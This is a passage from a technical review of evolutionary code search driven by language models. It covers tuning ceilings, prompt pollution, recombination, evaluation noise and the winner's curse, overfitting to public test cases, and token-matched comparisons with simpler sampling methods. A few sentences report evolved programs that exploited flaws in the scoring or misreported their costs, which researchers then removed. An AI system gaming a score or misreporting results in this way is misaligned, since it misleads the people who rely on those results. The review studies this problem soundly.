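The researchers estimated the highest score that tuning could reach for 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight numbers in each program and a range for each number. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings, the first eight of them at random. Tuning improved 22 of the programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. For 15 programs, all from mathematical tasks, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the program's run finally reached. Tuning matched or beat that score in 13 cases. The largest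 difference came on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886.

Since 24 attempts can miss the best setting, the true ceilings may be higher and the true gaps smaller still. But evolution produced the programs that were tuned, so the result casts doubt only on the late rounds of these runs, since the early rounds found the structures. The result also covers only mathematical tasks, and a program that happens to expose more numbers has more room for tuning. Within those limits, a language model is an expensive tool for changing 0.99992 to 0.99988, and a loop could leave such changes to an optimizer. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend that papers report the tuning ceiling next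 to the headline score.

### Prompts full of failed attempts

Repetition may also come from what the loop shows the model. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 200 experiments, many of them 1,000 steps long. One task was to recover the equation of motion of a damped oscillator from synthetic data. Across ten runs of OpenEvolve, the worst run's equation had more than 1,000 times the error of the best run's. Runs that did not find a good equation early seldom found one later.

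Yan and colleagues attribute this to three failure modes, and their system, PACEvolve, has a remedy for each. They call the most basic one context pollution. Most attempts fail, so a prompt that summarizes a run's history fills up with failures, and the model keeps proposing variations of them. PACEvolve therefore stores general ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimizer, separately from the trials of each idea, such as a particular momentum value. A model call checks whether a new idea really differs from the stored ones. When an idea has too many trials, the model condenses them into a few findings, and when there are too many ideas, it drops the least promising. The system keeps a permanent record of what it dropped so it can recognize old failures if the model proposes them again.

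In mode collapse, the search keeps refining one kind of solution and stops trying others. PACEvolve detects this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to a target each improvement covers:

R(t) = (s(t−1) − s(t)) / (s(t−1) − r).

Here s(t) is the lowest error so far and r is the target. With a target of zero, reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.08 counts as much as reducing it from 0.010 to 0.008, since each covers a fifth of the distance. The system keeps a running average,

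m(t) = β m(t−1) + (1 − β) R(t),

where β sets how slowly the average forgets. At β = 0.9, it shrinks to a tenth after 22 rounds without progress. Once it falls below a threshold, the system returns to an earlier state of the run, preferably a very early one, and removes everything since then from the prompt.

Weak collaboration occurs between islands. FunSearch restarts its weaker islands on a fixed schedule, even if they are still making progress. In PACEvolve, an island whose progress stalls either returns to an earlier state or borrows from another island. Borrowing is more likely when another island has covered more of its distance to the target. An island already in the lead tends to return to an earlier state.

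Yan and colleagues report better results than earlier frameworks on the equation task, on code for graphics chips and on the training of a small language model. They offer their explanation of why slow starters stay behind as a hypothesis. The pattern alone doesn't show that the prompt is the cause, because a run that begins with a poor type of equation might stall whatever its prompt contains.

If they are right, it complicates one remedy that Pelleriti and colleagues suggest for repeated code, which is to show the model what earlier edits deleted. A longer list of failures in the prompt could lead the model to produce more like them. Checking new proposals against a record kept outside the prompt avoids that risk. But AlphaEvolve's no-evolution test suggests that a loop can't leave the history out altogether.

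### Whether recombination reaches further

A more fundamental limit would be that some good candidates are practically out of the model's reach, however many outputs it generates. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, argue that methods that only extend the model's own text have this limit. Examples are best-of-N sampling and tree search, which continues the most promising partial answers. They argue that such methods stay within a narrow "entropy shell" of outputs, and that recombining parts of different outputs can get beyond it.

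A biased coin shows what a shell is. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, nearly every series of 1,000 tosses has about 900 heads. The single most likely series, all heads, almost never occurs, and neither does one with 500 heads. Text from a language model behaves similarly. Let S(y) = −log P(y) be the surprisal of an output y, which is larger the less likely the model is to write y, and let H be the average surprisal. The shell consists of the outputs of T tokens for which

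|S(y) − H| ≤ εT,

where ε sets the width. Splicing pieces from independent outputs tends to raise the surprisal, because the second piece no longer follows from the first.

An earlier version of the paper presented this as a theorem. The revised version calls it an intuition and "not a formal theory", and the argument's assumptions show why. It assumes that the model's uncertainty about the next token never exceeds some limit κ, whatever text came before, and it works only if ε is larger than κ. But the average uncertainty per token can't exceed κ either, so ε is also larger than that average. The shell is therefore not narrow for long outputs. Its lower edge is below zero, where no output can be, and its upper edge is at more than twice the average surprisal.

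The other assumption is that each token gives at least ρ units of information about the next. Splicing independent outputs with m cuts then raises the average surprisal by at least mρ, and the argument guarantees an escape only if mρ is greater than εT + log 2. The number of cuts must therefore grow with the length of the output. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.7, for example, an output of 500 tokens would need 351 cuts, whereas an ordinary crossover makes one. The argument also doesn't cover how the method recombines programs. Programs rarely work after a direct splice, so Xu and colleagues give the model both parents and ask it to write a new program, which is ordinary model output from a different prompt.

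Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of recombination. They took 4,000 answers to mathematics problems from a model with 3 billion weights and defined the shell as the middle 80% by surprisal per token. Of the model's new continuations, 10.2% were above the upper edge, as the definition implies. The share was 33.0% for direct splices and 27.3% for rewrites that the model produced from a donor segment. Recombination thus made surprising outputs about three times as common, but most recombined outputs stayed below the upper edge. Although the shell is narrow in terms of probability, more than 10^34 different outputs of 500 tokens are possible at the experiment's median surprisal of 0.16 per token. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that an output can be surprising because it is nonsense.

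The second half of their method therefore breaks a task into smaller goals with their own checks and gives candidates partial credit. One example asks for the record label of the artist who recorded the album *Back to Bedlam*. One line of reasoning gave the answer Atlantic Records. Another identified both Atlantic and Custard Records as involved but still gave a wrong answer. The second received more partial credit, and moving one of its steps into the first produced the correct answer, Custard Records.

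Xu and colleagues added the method to ShinkaEvolve and, with GPT-5 as the model, packed 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The average sum over three runs rose from 2.478 to 2.623, close to AlphaEvolve's 2.635. Only a separate test on logic puzzles compared the two halves of the method. Removing recombination lowered accuracy, but removing the smaller goals lowered it to about the level of ordinary training or below. At least on those puzzles, better scoring of partial answers contributed more than the wider range of candidates.

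### A genetic algorithm on the same programs

The most direct test of what a language model adds is to replace it with fixed mutations and keep the rest of the loop similar. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) did this for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code stores k logical qubits (quantum bits) in a larger number of physical ones. Its distance is the smallest number of qubits on which errors can corrupt the stored information without detection. A useful code needs both a high k and a high distance.

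The IBM researchers studied a family of codes in which two polynomials define each code. They used OpenEvolve to evolve Python programs that generate pairs of polynomials for codes of any size, so that a single edit can express a pattern for all sizes. They chose this representation themselves and wrote the starting program, about 300 lines long, by hand.

The comparison used a genetic algorithm, an older kind of evolutionary search, that worked on the same type of program. It could change whole numbers and loop limits, and could copy, delete, splice or reorder blocks of code. The score was the sum of the highest k found at each of eight sizes. The starting program scored 276, and the language model's best program scored 704. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 over five runs, 47% more than the language model's best. It needed 14,000 evaluations, compared with 213,000 in one of the language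 model's campaigns and about 50,000 in another that reached the same total as the first.

But the codes behind the genetic algorithm's total all had a distance of 2 or less, so they can't correct even a single error. The language model's programs also produced codes with a distance of 12. The comparison is unfair to both methods. The genetic algorithm's score didn't reward distance. The model had many more evaluations, but the distance estimates in its score were up to 12 times too high. Still, the 47% shows that fixed mutations can be very efficient when the score is exact and rewards a single quantity, which fits the results on tuning.

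The language model's clearest contribution was a new strategy called the "Pure-Axis" rule, under which each polynomial uses only one of the two variables. The best program of the first campaign was five edits away from the starting program, and the last edit, which added this rule, raised its score by 40%. The genetic algorithm could rearrange the strategies in a program but had no mutation that writes a new one. However, specialists already knew the type of code this rule produces, and every example the search found has a distance of only 2 or 4. In the first three campaigns, which allowed only polynomials with three terms, the codes with a distance of 12 came from a pattern that mixes both variables, and the researchers had put that pattern into the starting program.

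The model also produced repeats that a comparison of program text would miss. Of the 154 pairs of polynomials from those campaigns, 87 were of the Pure-Axis type, and these described only 12 different codes. In the third campaign, roughly the last 275 of 500 rounds produced only one improvement, of 1.2%. The fourth campaign found 45 new codes after the researchers allowed polynomials with more terms. They had also changed the archive's features and the distance checks, so it isn't clear which change led to the new codes.

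## Scoring candidates: how noisy tests pick the wrong winner

A loop may build on a worse candidate even when its archive contains a better one, because test scores depend partly on luck. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent that solves a problem on one attempt may fail on the next. The test questions are also only a sample of the tasks people care about, and a candidate may happen to do better on that sample than on the rest.

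Turning off the randomness doesn't remove all the variation. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with the model set to always pick the likeliest next word. On the second test, it seemed to have learned to solve six problems and forgotten how to solve nine. Most such changes came from servers processing many requests together. In a further test, 16 verdicts changed between runs when the requests were sent together, and four changed when they were sent one at a time. When each problem was judged by 128 answers instead of one, only one apparent change remained.

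### The luckiest candidate

The score of candidate i can be written as

x(i) = q(i) + e(i),

where q(i) is its true quality and e(i) is noise that averages zero. Any single candidate's score is therefore right on average. The highest of many scores is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come first if its noise was favorable. This is the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is also known as the winner's curse.

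If n candidates have the same true quality q, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected top score is

q + σ E(n), where E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The integral combines the chance that one candidate's noise equals x with the chance that the other n − 1 fall below it, and the factor n accounts for any candidate being the possible winner. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of E(n), including 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 2.75 for 200.

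Suppose a search produces 50 agents that each solve 40% of problems in the long run, and scores each on 90 independent answers. The standard error, or typical size of the noise, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 90), about 5.2 percentage points. The top scorer will average about 51.6%, although it is no better than the others, and will average 40% on a retest. With 200 such agents, the top score would average 54.2%, so a longer search raises the best score even if the agents don't improve.

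### How much of the lead is real

In practice, some candidates are better than others. If their true qualities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation s, then on average the real share of the winner's lead over the mean is

h² = s² / (s² + σ²),

and the rest should vanish on retesting. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that this is the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring.

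The table applies these formulas to 50 agents with a mean accuracy of 40%. In the last two columns, true accuracy varies between agents with a standard deviation of three points.

| Answers per agent | Standard error (points) | Top score, all agents equal | Top score, agents differ | True accuracy of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5.2 | 51.6% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| 360 | 2.6 | 45.8% | 48.9% | 45.1% |
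| 1,440 | 1.3 | 42.9% | 47.3% | 46.2% |

With 90 answers per agent, only a quarter of the winner's lead is real. Noise also makes the loop choose worse agents. With a perfect test, it would choose one with a true accuracy of 46.7%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from 90 to 360 answers per agent raises the total from 4,500 to 18,000 and improves the winner by 1.7 points. Halving the error again takes another 54,000 answers and adds 1.1 points.

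### Ninety answers per harness

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how this noise affects the automatic design of harnesses. A language model wrote harnesses that could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. The search scored each harness on three attempts at each of the 30 questions in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, or 90 answers in all. The 2025 competition was the held-out test.

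The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve with an earlier system called ADAS and with best-of-N sampling, which doesn't use evolution. Each search scored roughly 50 to 90 harnesses. For reference, the researchers also wrote a harness by hand that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

The harnesses selected by the three searches all lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. The majority vote lost only about 5, which may reflect harder questions in 2025, and it beat all three on the held-out test. The researchers then retested the selected harnesses with ten attempts per question. On the same 2024 questions, the harnesses scored lower than the searches had reported, so harder questions can't explain that drop. The ranking also changed. Best-of-N sampling had looked like the best of the three searches, but after the retest, ShinkaEvolve's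 harness had a 49% chance of outscoring the best-of-N harness in a single run.

The 90 answers in this experiment are not independent, because they include three attempts at each of 30 questions. A model gets some questions right almost every time and others almost never, so rerunning a harness on the same questions changes its score by less than the 5.2 points in the example above. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing this noise to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question, which implies about 2.2 points of noise at three attempts. The best of 50 equal harnesses would then gain about 5 points from luck, roughly the difference between the searches' losses and the majority vote's. This check is rough because the estimate comes from one harness on the 2025 questions. The noise is larger than 5.2 points when the score is used to predict accuracy on new questions, because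 30 questions are a small sample.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that evolved harnesses generalized poorly to held-out tasks, this time on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Retesting the leaders

Scoring one harness typically costs $1 to $10, so giving every candidate 60 attempts per question would be very expensive. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an evaluation cascade like AlphaEvolve's, which can reduce both the role of luck and the cost. If 50 harnesses each take a small test of 90 answers and the top ten then take a larger one of 300, the total is 7,500 answers, compared with 15,000 if all 50 took the larger test.

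A cascade can still drop a good harness that was unlucky in the small test. Picking the best of the ten finalists also relies on noisy scores, so the winner's score is likely to be too high. If all ten have a true accuracy of 40% and each is scored on 300 independent answers, the highest score will average about 44%. The winner therefore needs a fresh test before anyone reports its accuracy. For this test, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers and a confidence interval.

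Their other remedy changes how the search compares harnesses. The probability of dominance is the chance that a single run of one harness outscores a single run of every rival:

P(A(1) > A(2), A(3), …, A(M)).

To estimate the probability of dominance, a program repeatedly draws one recorded score at random for each harness and calculates how often A(1) wins, counting each tie as half a win. Suppose one harness always scores 20%, while another scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth. The erratic harness has the higher average, 20.8%, but the steady one wins 90% of the comparisons. Which is the better choice depends on the use, since someone who plans to run a harness thousands of times may care more about the average. The estimate is calculated from the recorded scores, so it can't correct for having too few of them.

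With both remedies, best-of-N sampling selected a harness that beat every harness found without them. But it only roughly matched a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines to write by hand. Because the researchers combined the two remedies, the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

### Public and private test cases

Scores can mislead even when they hardly change from run to run. Gideoni and colleagues found little variation in scores on the AtCoder contest problems, which supply ten of the tasks in EvoTrace. AtCoder judges programs on private test cases, which the evolutionary runs in EvoTrace never used. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored those runs on the private cases for 30 combinations of framework and problem, comparing each starting program with the program that scored best on the public cases.

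In nine of the 30, the private score rose along with the public one. In another nine, the private score fell even though the public score rose, which they count as overfitting. In the other 12, the private score did not change.

| Framework | Cases scored | Both scores improved | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

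The paper's text says that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Some losses are tiny, such as the one and three rating points EvoX lost, and only three of the nine exceed 200. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private cases while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. There are too few cases per framework to tell which one overfits least, but the counts do show that a higher public score is weak evidence of a better program on these problems.

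### Using the same test round after round

An evolutionary loop usually selects on the same questions in every round, so score gains from luck can build up. Hu and Tang measured this with small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After 20 rounds, reported scores were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the loop selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it selected on 256.

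The larger set sometimes also led to better instructions. On a task that sorts questions by type, a model with 1.5 billion weights gained 24.2 points on the held-out questions when it selected instructions using 256 questions, and 13.7 points when it used 16. On school mathematics, where no version of the loop gained much, set size made no clear difference.

Larger tests leave less of the evaluation budget for new candidates. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA with a fixed number of evaluations, and it collected 91 candidates with 16 validation questions but only nine with 256. The larger set did not produce larger real gains on the two tasks tested at this budget. However, the scores GEPA selects on were much less reliable with the small set. In a shorter run on sorting bank customers' requests, the small set's scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, when the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results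 come from separate test sets, so this problem doesn't affect them.

A loop could also require stronger evidence before it accepts a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting. The test starts with a stake of 1 and uses only questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. Each question multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the new version was right and by 0.5 if the old one was. The loop accepts the change when the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses and more wins otherwise. A change that is no improvement has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted.

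Shawn compared PACE with the usual rule, which accepts any higher score, on agents whose instructions contained one deliberately harmful line. The usual rule accepted three or more changes per run on average, and 30 to 42% of them did not help on a separate set of questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful line.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, however, none of the stricter rules reliably beat the usual rule over whole runs, and a conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on the question-sorting task. The results may differ because the available improvements differed in size. Removing Shawn's harmful line had a large effect that even a strict test could detect, whereas a strict test on 16 questions will miss many smaller gains. The usual rule may also become stricter by itself, because a version accepted partly by luck has an inflated score that later versions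 must beat. The data fit this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism.

Measuring the final gain accurately is easier than improving the choices along the way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist when the search ends and repeatedly split a set of fresh questions in two. They use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted result, then report the average over many splits. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This added a tenth to the evaluation budget of their 16-question loops and removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh questions can't reveal a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scoring, because the same flaw affects the new scores.

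## Selecting candidates: evolution compared with plain sampling and refinement

After scoring its candidates, a loop must choose which to build on. AlphaEvolve and similar open-source systems draw parents from an archive, and in AlphaEvolve's ablation, building on earlier programs worked better than starting from the same program each time. But a loop can also build on earlier work without an archive, and several studies from 2026 compare archives with these simpler methods.

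### Four ways to spend a budget

Suppose the budget covers writing and testing 12 programs. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes all 12 from the problem statement, with no test results in its prompt. The harness submits the one with the highest score.

In sequential refinement, the model writes one program and the harness runs it on the public test cases. The model then receives the program with its scores and error messages and writes a new version. This happens eleven times, and each prompt contains the best version so far, plus the latest version if it was worse.

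Independent refinement splits the budget into shorter chains, such as two chains of six programs each, and starts each chain from the problem statement. With two chains, a bad first idea wastes at most half the budget.

At each step, archive-based evolution draws a parent and a few inspirations from its stored programs, so one program can combine ideas from separate lineages, as candidate E did in the packing example.

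Refinement makes variants, scores them and builds on the better ones, so in the broad sense it is evolutionary search with a single parent. The dispute is about what other evolutionary methods add to this, such as an archive of earlier programs. Archive-based methods also use more computation per program than best-of-N sampling, because their prompts contain several whole programs and a best-of-N prompt contains only the problem statement. A comparison that lets each method generate 12 programs therefore gives evolution more computation.

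### Diminishing returns from sampling

Best-of-N sampling improves slowly as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected-maximum formula from the previous section gives a best score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 samples and about 3.9 for 10,000. Drawing 100 times as many samples therefore adds less than 1.5 standard deviations.

Revising good programs can do better than sampling new ones because it shifts the whole distribution of scores upward. Suppose new programs average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 then scores about 75, and the best of 10,000 about 89. Suppose the model then revises the 75-point program, and revisions average five points less than their parent, with a standard deviation of five. The best of 100 revisions scores about 82.5, and the best of 100 revisions of that program scores about 90. This process generates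 300 programs in total and does about as well as sampling 10,000 new ones.

Evolutionary search works only while revisions keep improving the programs. If the maximum score on a task is 75 points, 100 independent samples will usually reach it, leaving nothing for revision to improve. Fresh samples may also do better than any number of revisions if the first good program can't be improved much further.

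### Three kinds of task, two simple methods

Gideoni and colleagues compared evolution with best-of-N sampling and with a method they call sequential conditioned sampling. For mathematical problems, the model first writes 20 programs from the problem statement. For each program in the next generation, the harness randomly picks three programs that ran without errors and adds them and their scores to the prompt. After ten generations, the process restarts from scratch. Scores don't affect which programs are picked, so the method tests whether seeing earlier work helps without selection by score.

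The mathematical tasks were nine bounds from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, which let ShinkaEvolve test 500 to 800 programs. Another ten tasks were competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. The evolutionary system for these was AIDE, a tree search built for such competitions. The last ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of AtCoder contests whose problems have no known exact solution.

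| Tasks | Budget per task | Evolutionary system | Best-of-N did better | Conditioned sampling did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 2 of 9, with 2 ties | 4 of 9, with 2 ties |
| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| AtCoder contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that simple baselines match or beat the more complex systems in every domain. Conditioned sampling did, but best-of-N lost on five of the nine bounds and eight of the ten Kaggle competitions. On those tasks, showing the model earlier programs helped, but choosing those programs by score brought no clear benefit.

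Several details weaken the comparison. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. With only fifty programs, an archive has few candidates to select from. On Kaggle, first drafts almost never ran, so the researchers let both simple methods debug each program until it ran, which meant that even best-of-N used feedback.

The budgets may also have been too small for the hardest problem, the kissing number in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. With a $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both simple methods reached 438.

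### Changing the problem

A larger improvement came from changing what the programs were allowed to search. One of the nine problems concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f never goes negative. The uncertainty inequality states that, for functions meeting certain conditions,

A(f) A(f̂) ≥ C,

and the task is to find a function whose product is as small as possible, which gives an upper bound on C. Mathematicians had built such functions from the series

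f(x) = Σ α(n) H(4n)(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²),

where the H are a standard family called Hermite polynomials. Every function of this form is its own Fourier transform, so only the coefficients α(n) remain to be chosen. With the first four terms, mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept the four terms and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. Restricting the circle-packing problem worsened the results. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the limit.

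The researchers infer that the search space determines the best achievable result and that different methods get about equally close to it. The first claim is well supported, but the evidence for the second comes partly from easy cases, since a handful of coefficients is a small space in which any reasonable optimizer should find the best values. The methods did differ in larger spaces. On the Heilbronn problem, for example, conditioned sampling reached 0.0365 and best-of-N reached 0.0334.

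Georgiev and colleagues had a similar experience with AlphaEvolve itself. One problem asks for a small Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The plane has q² points, and mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^1.5 of them when q is a perfect square. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. The researchers then stated in the prompt that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, and the system eventually found several sets that left out that many. In another problem, which asks for cylinders that all touch one another, they got better results by scoring the distances between cylinders instead of counting how many touched. They also found that subject experts got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

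Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice such as placing larger circles near the center. The system found its best known packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse. If each system in a comparison uses its own prompt, the result may reflect differences in the prompts more than differences in the search.

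### The token price of a tested program

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave every method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, worth about four dollars, on all 40 problems of ALE-Bench. The budget covered every call, including those that wrote notes or checked for duplicates. They define the token price of a tested program as

π(b) = b / n(b),

where n(b) is the number of programs a search has tested by the time it has spent b tokens. They published their predictions to a fixed record before the main experiment and ran each method three times. A search saw five public test cases per problem, and hidden cases determined the final score, which is in AtCoder's performance points.

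| Method | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 6,300 | 1426 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 16,700 | 1458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 12,800 | 1429 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 14,600 | 1542 |
| ShinkaEvolve (port) | 27 | 22,200 | 1402 |

FlashEvolve, the researchers' own system, runs short refinement chains, starts most of them from the best program so far, and stops those that stall. Independent refinement, which has none of these rules, did about as well. Independent refinement scored 133 points more than best-of-N and 158 more than a port of ShinkaEvolve, which the researchers adapted to their setup, and both differences are statistically significant. In a separate batch, a port of OpenEvolve scored about 200 points less than either FlashEvolve or independent refinement.

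The archive explains part of the gap. Inspiration programs took up 46% of each prompt the ShinkaEvolve port used to request a change, and a fifth of those calls produced no testable program. But the number of tokens used per tested program doesn't explain the whole gap. With 1.2 million tokens, the port tested more programs (47) than FlashEvolve did with half as many tokens, yet it scored 108 points lower and gained less from each program.

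Refinement seems to work because of feedback. When Xu and colleagues reduced the feedback to a total score and the number of valid cases, independent refinement fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next turn, down from 52%. Final scores also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

FlashEvolve also shows how building only on the best program can go wrong. On one contest problem, it scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In each of those nine runs, the first program passed no public case, later programs did no better, and every chain built on the "best" program started from that first one. Independent refinement scored 1433 on the same problem in the main experiment, so fresh starts can get a search past a failed first program without an archive.

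Refinement beats best-of-N less consistently than it beats the port. On ten AtCoder contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, the researchers scored each method as a percentage of the best result that any of the six methods reached on each test case. Best-of-N got 75.2%, independent refinement 73.2% and the port 62.1%. On another 36 optimization problems, the refinement methods led best-of-N by only 2 to 5 points out of 100. With Gemini 3 Flash in place of Claude, the methods scored nearly the same on ALE-Bench.

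### Six samples for the price of one proposal

Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM made a related comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), using five tasks, two in mathematics and three in computer systems design. From the logs of 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, all with GPT-5 mini, they found that one evolved program took about as much computation as six independent samples. Earlier comparisons with equal numbers of programs had therefore given sampling about a sixth of the computation that evolution received.

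When evolution and plain sampling used the same number of tokens, and after the researchers removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's for 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. For the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28% higher. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps improving it on Heilbronn, while on the other tasks a fresh sample does almost as well.

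One paper calls much of evolution's published advantage an accounting artifact, but its own correction is small. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs lowered evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%. This fits the statistics of picking the best of many samples, since taking six times as many raises the expected best score only slightly.

A lead of a few percent can also matter a great deal to someone who wants a new record. On circle packing, EvoX and AdaEvolve were 4% ahead of sampling. They reached about 2.636, so sampling must have stopped near 2.53. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's record on this problem was less than 0.1% better than the previous one.

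Evolution's lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 30% on the three systems tasks. The size of the sample pool also limited the budgets to about a fifth of the logged evolutionary runs. At that point, doubling the number of samples added less than 4% on every task, while the evolutionary systems were still improving, so a larger budget would probably have favored them.

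### Rankings that reverse

The IBM team had already used these runs to ask whether the usual way of ranking evolutionary systems is reliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), each system ran 40 times on each task, for 200 rounds per run. Researchers usually report between one and three runs. To find out what k runs would have achieved, Oved and colleagues sorted the 40 final scores from lowest to highest, M(1) to M(40), and calculated

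E(best of k) = Σ M(j) C(j−1, k−1) / C(40, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs from j = k to 40. The fraction is the chance that the j-th score is the highest in a random group of k.

| Task | System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) | EvoX | 2.96 | 3.52 |
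| | OpenEvolve | 2.93 | 3.39 |
| | AdaEvolve | 3.04 | 3.50 |

On Cloudcast, where the task is to find cheap ways to send data to many data centers, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with 40. On Heilbronn, it overtook AdaEvolve. But for k = 40 the formula returns the highest score, so the last column depends on one program per system. EvoX's program on Cloudcast is suspect because the later audit in the token study found that a leading EvoX program had misreported its costs. Without that program, EvoX was no longer ahead of AdaEvolve. The Heilbronn reversal doesn't have this problem, though the final margin is under 1%.

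The study also found that the best way to split a budget across runs differs between systems. With a budget of about 800 programs on PRISM, a scheduling task for language-model servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. On the same task, EvoX gained nothing after round 60 even with the full budget, so starting new runs would have been better than continuing. Oved and colleagues found these splits only after the runs had finished, and have no method for predicting them.

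### The no-free-lunch theorem

That no system leads everywhere may call to mind the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and let f be any assignment of scores to candidates. For any two search methods a and b that never test the same candidate twice, and any sequence d of m observed scores,

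Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible f. Averaged over all conceivable problems, no method finds good scores faster than any other, and blind guessing does as well as evolution.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible combinations of scores. If we test A and it scores 1, four combinations remain. B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does C, so knowing A's score gives no reason to try B before C or C before B.

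The theorem has little bearing on real problems because it gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to programs, and in nearly all of them similar programs have unrelated scores. Real evaluators tend to give similar programs related scores. For example, changing one constant in a packing program usually has little effect on how well it packs, so a good program is evidence that similar ones are worth testing. Language models also propose code that resembles what people have found useful. In addition, the theorem doesn't account for the compute each test takes, and its conclusion that all methods perform equally on average doesn't hold for a method that keeps testing duplicates. Experiments on real tasks are therefore needed to determine whether an archive improves results enough to justify the tokens it uses.

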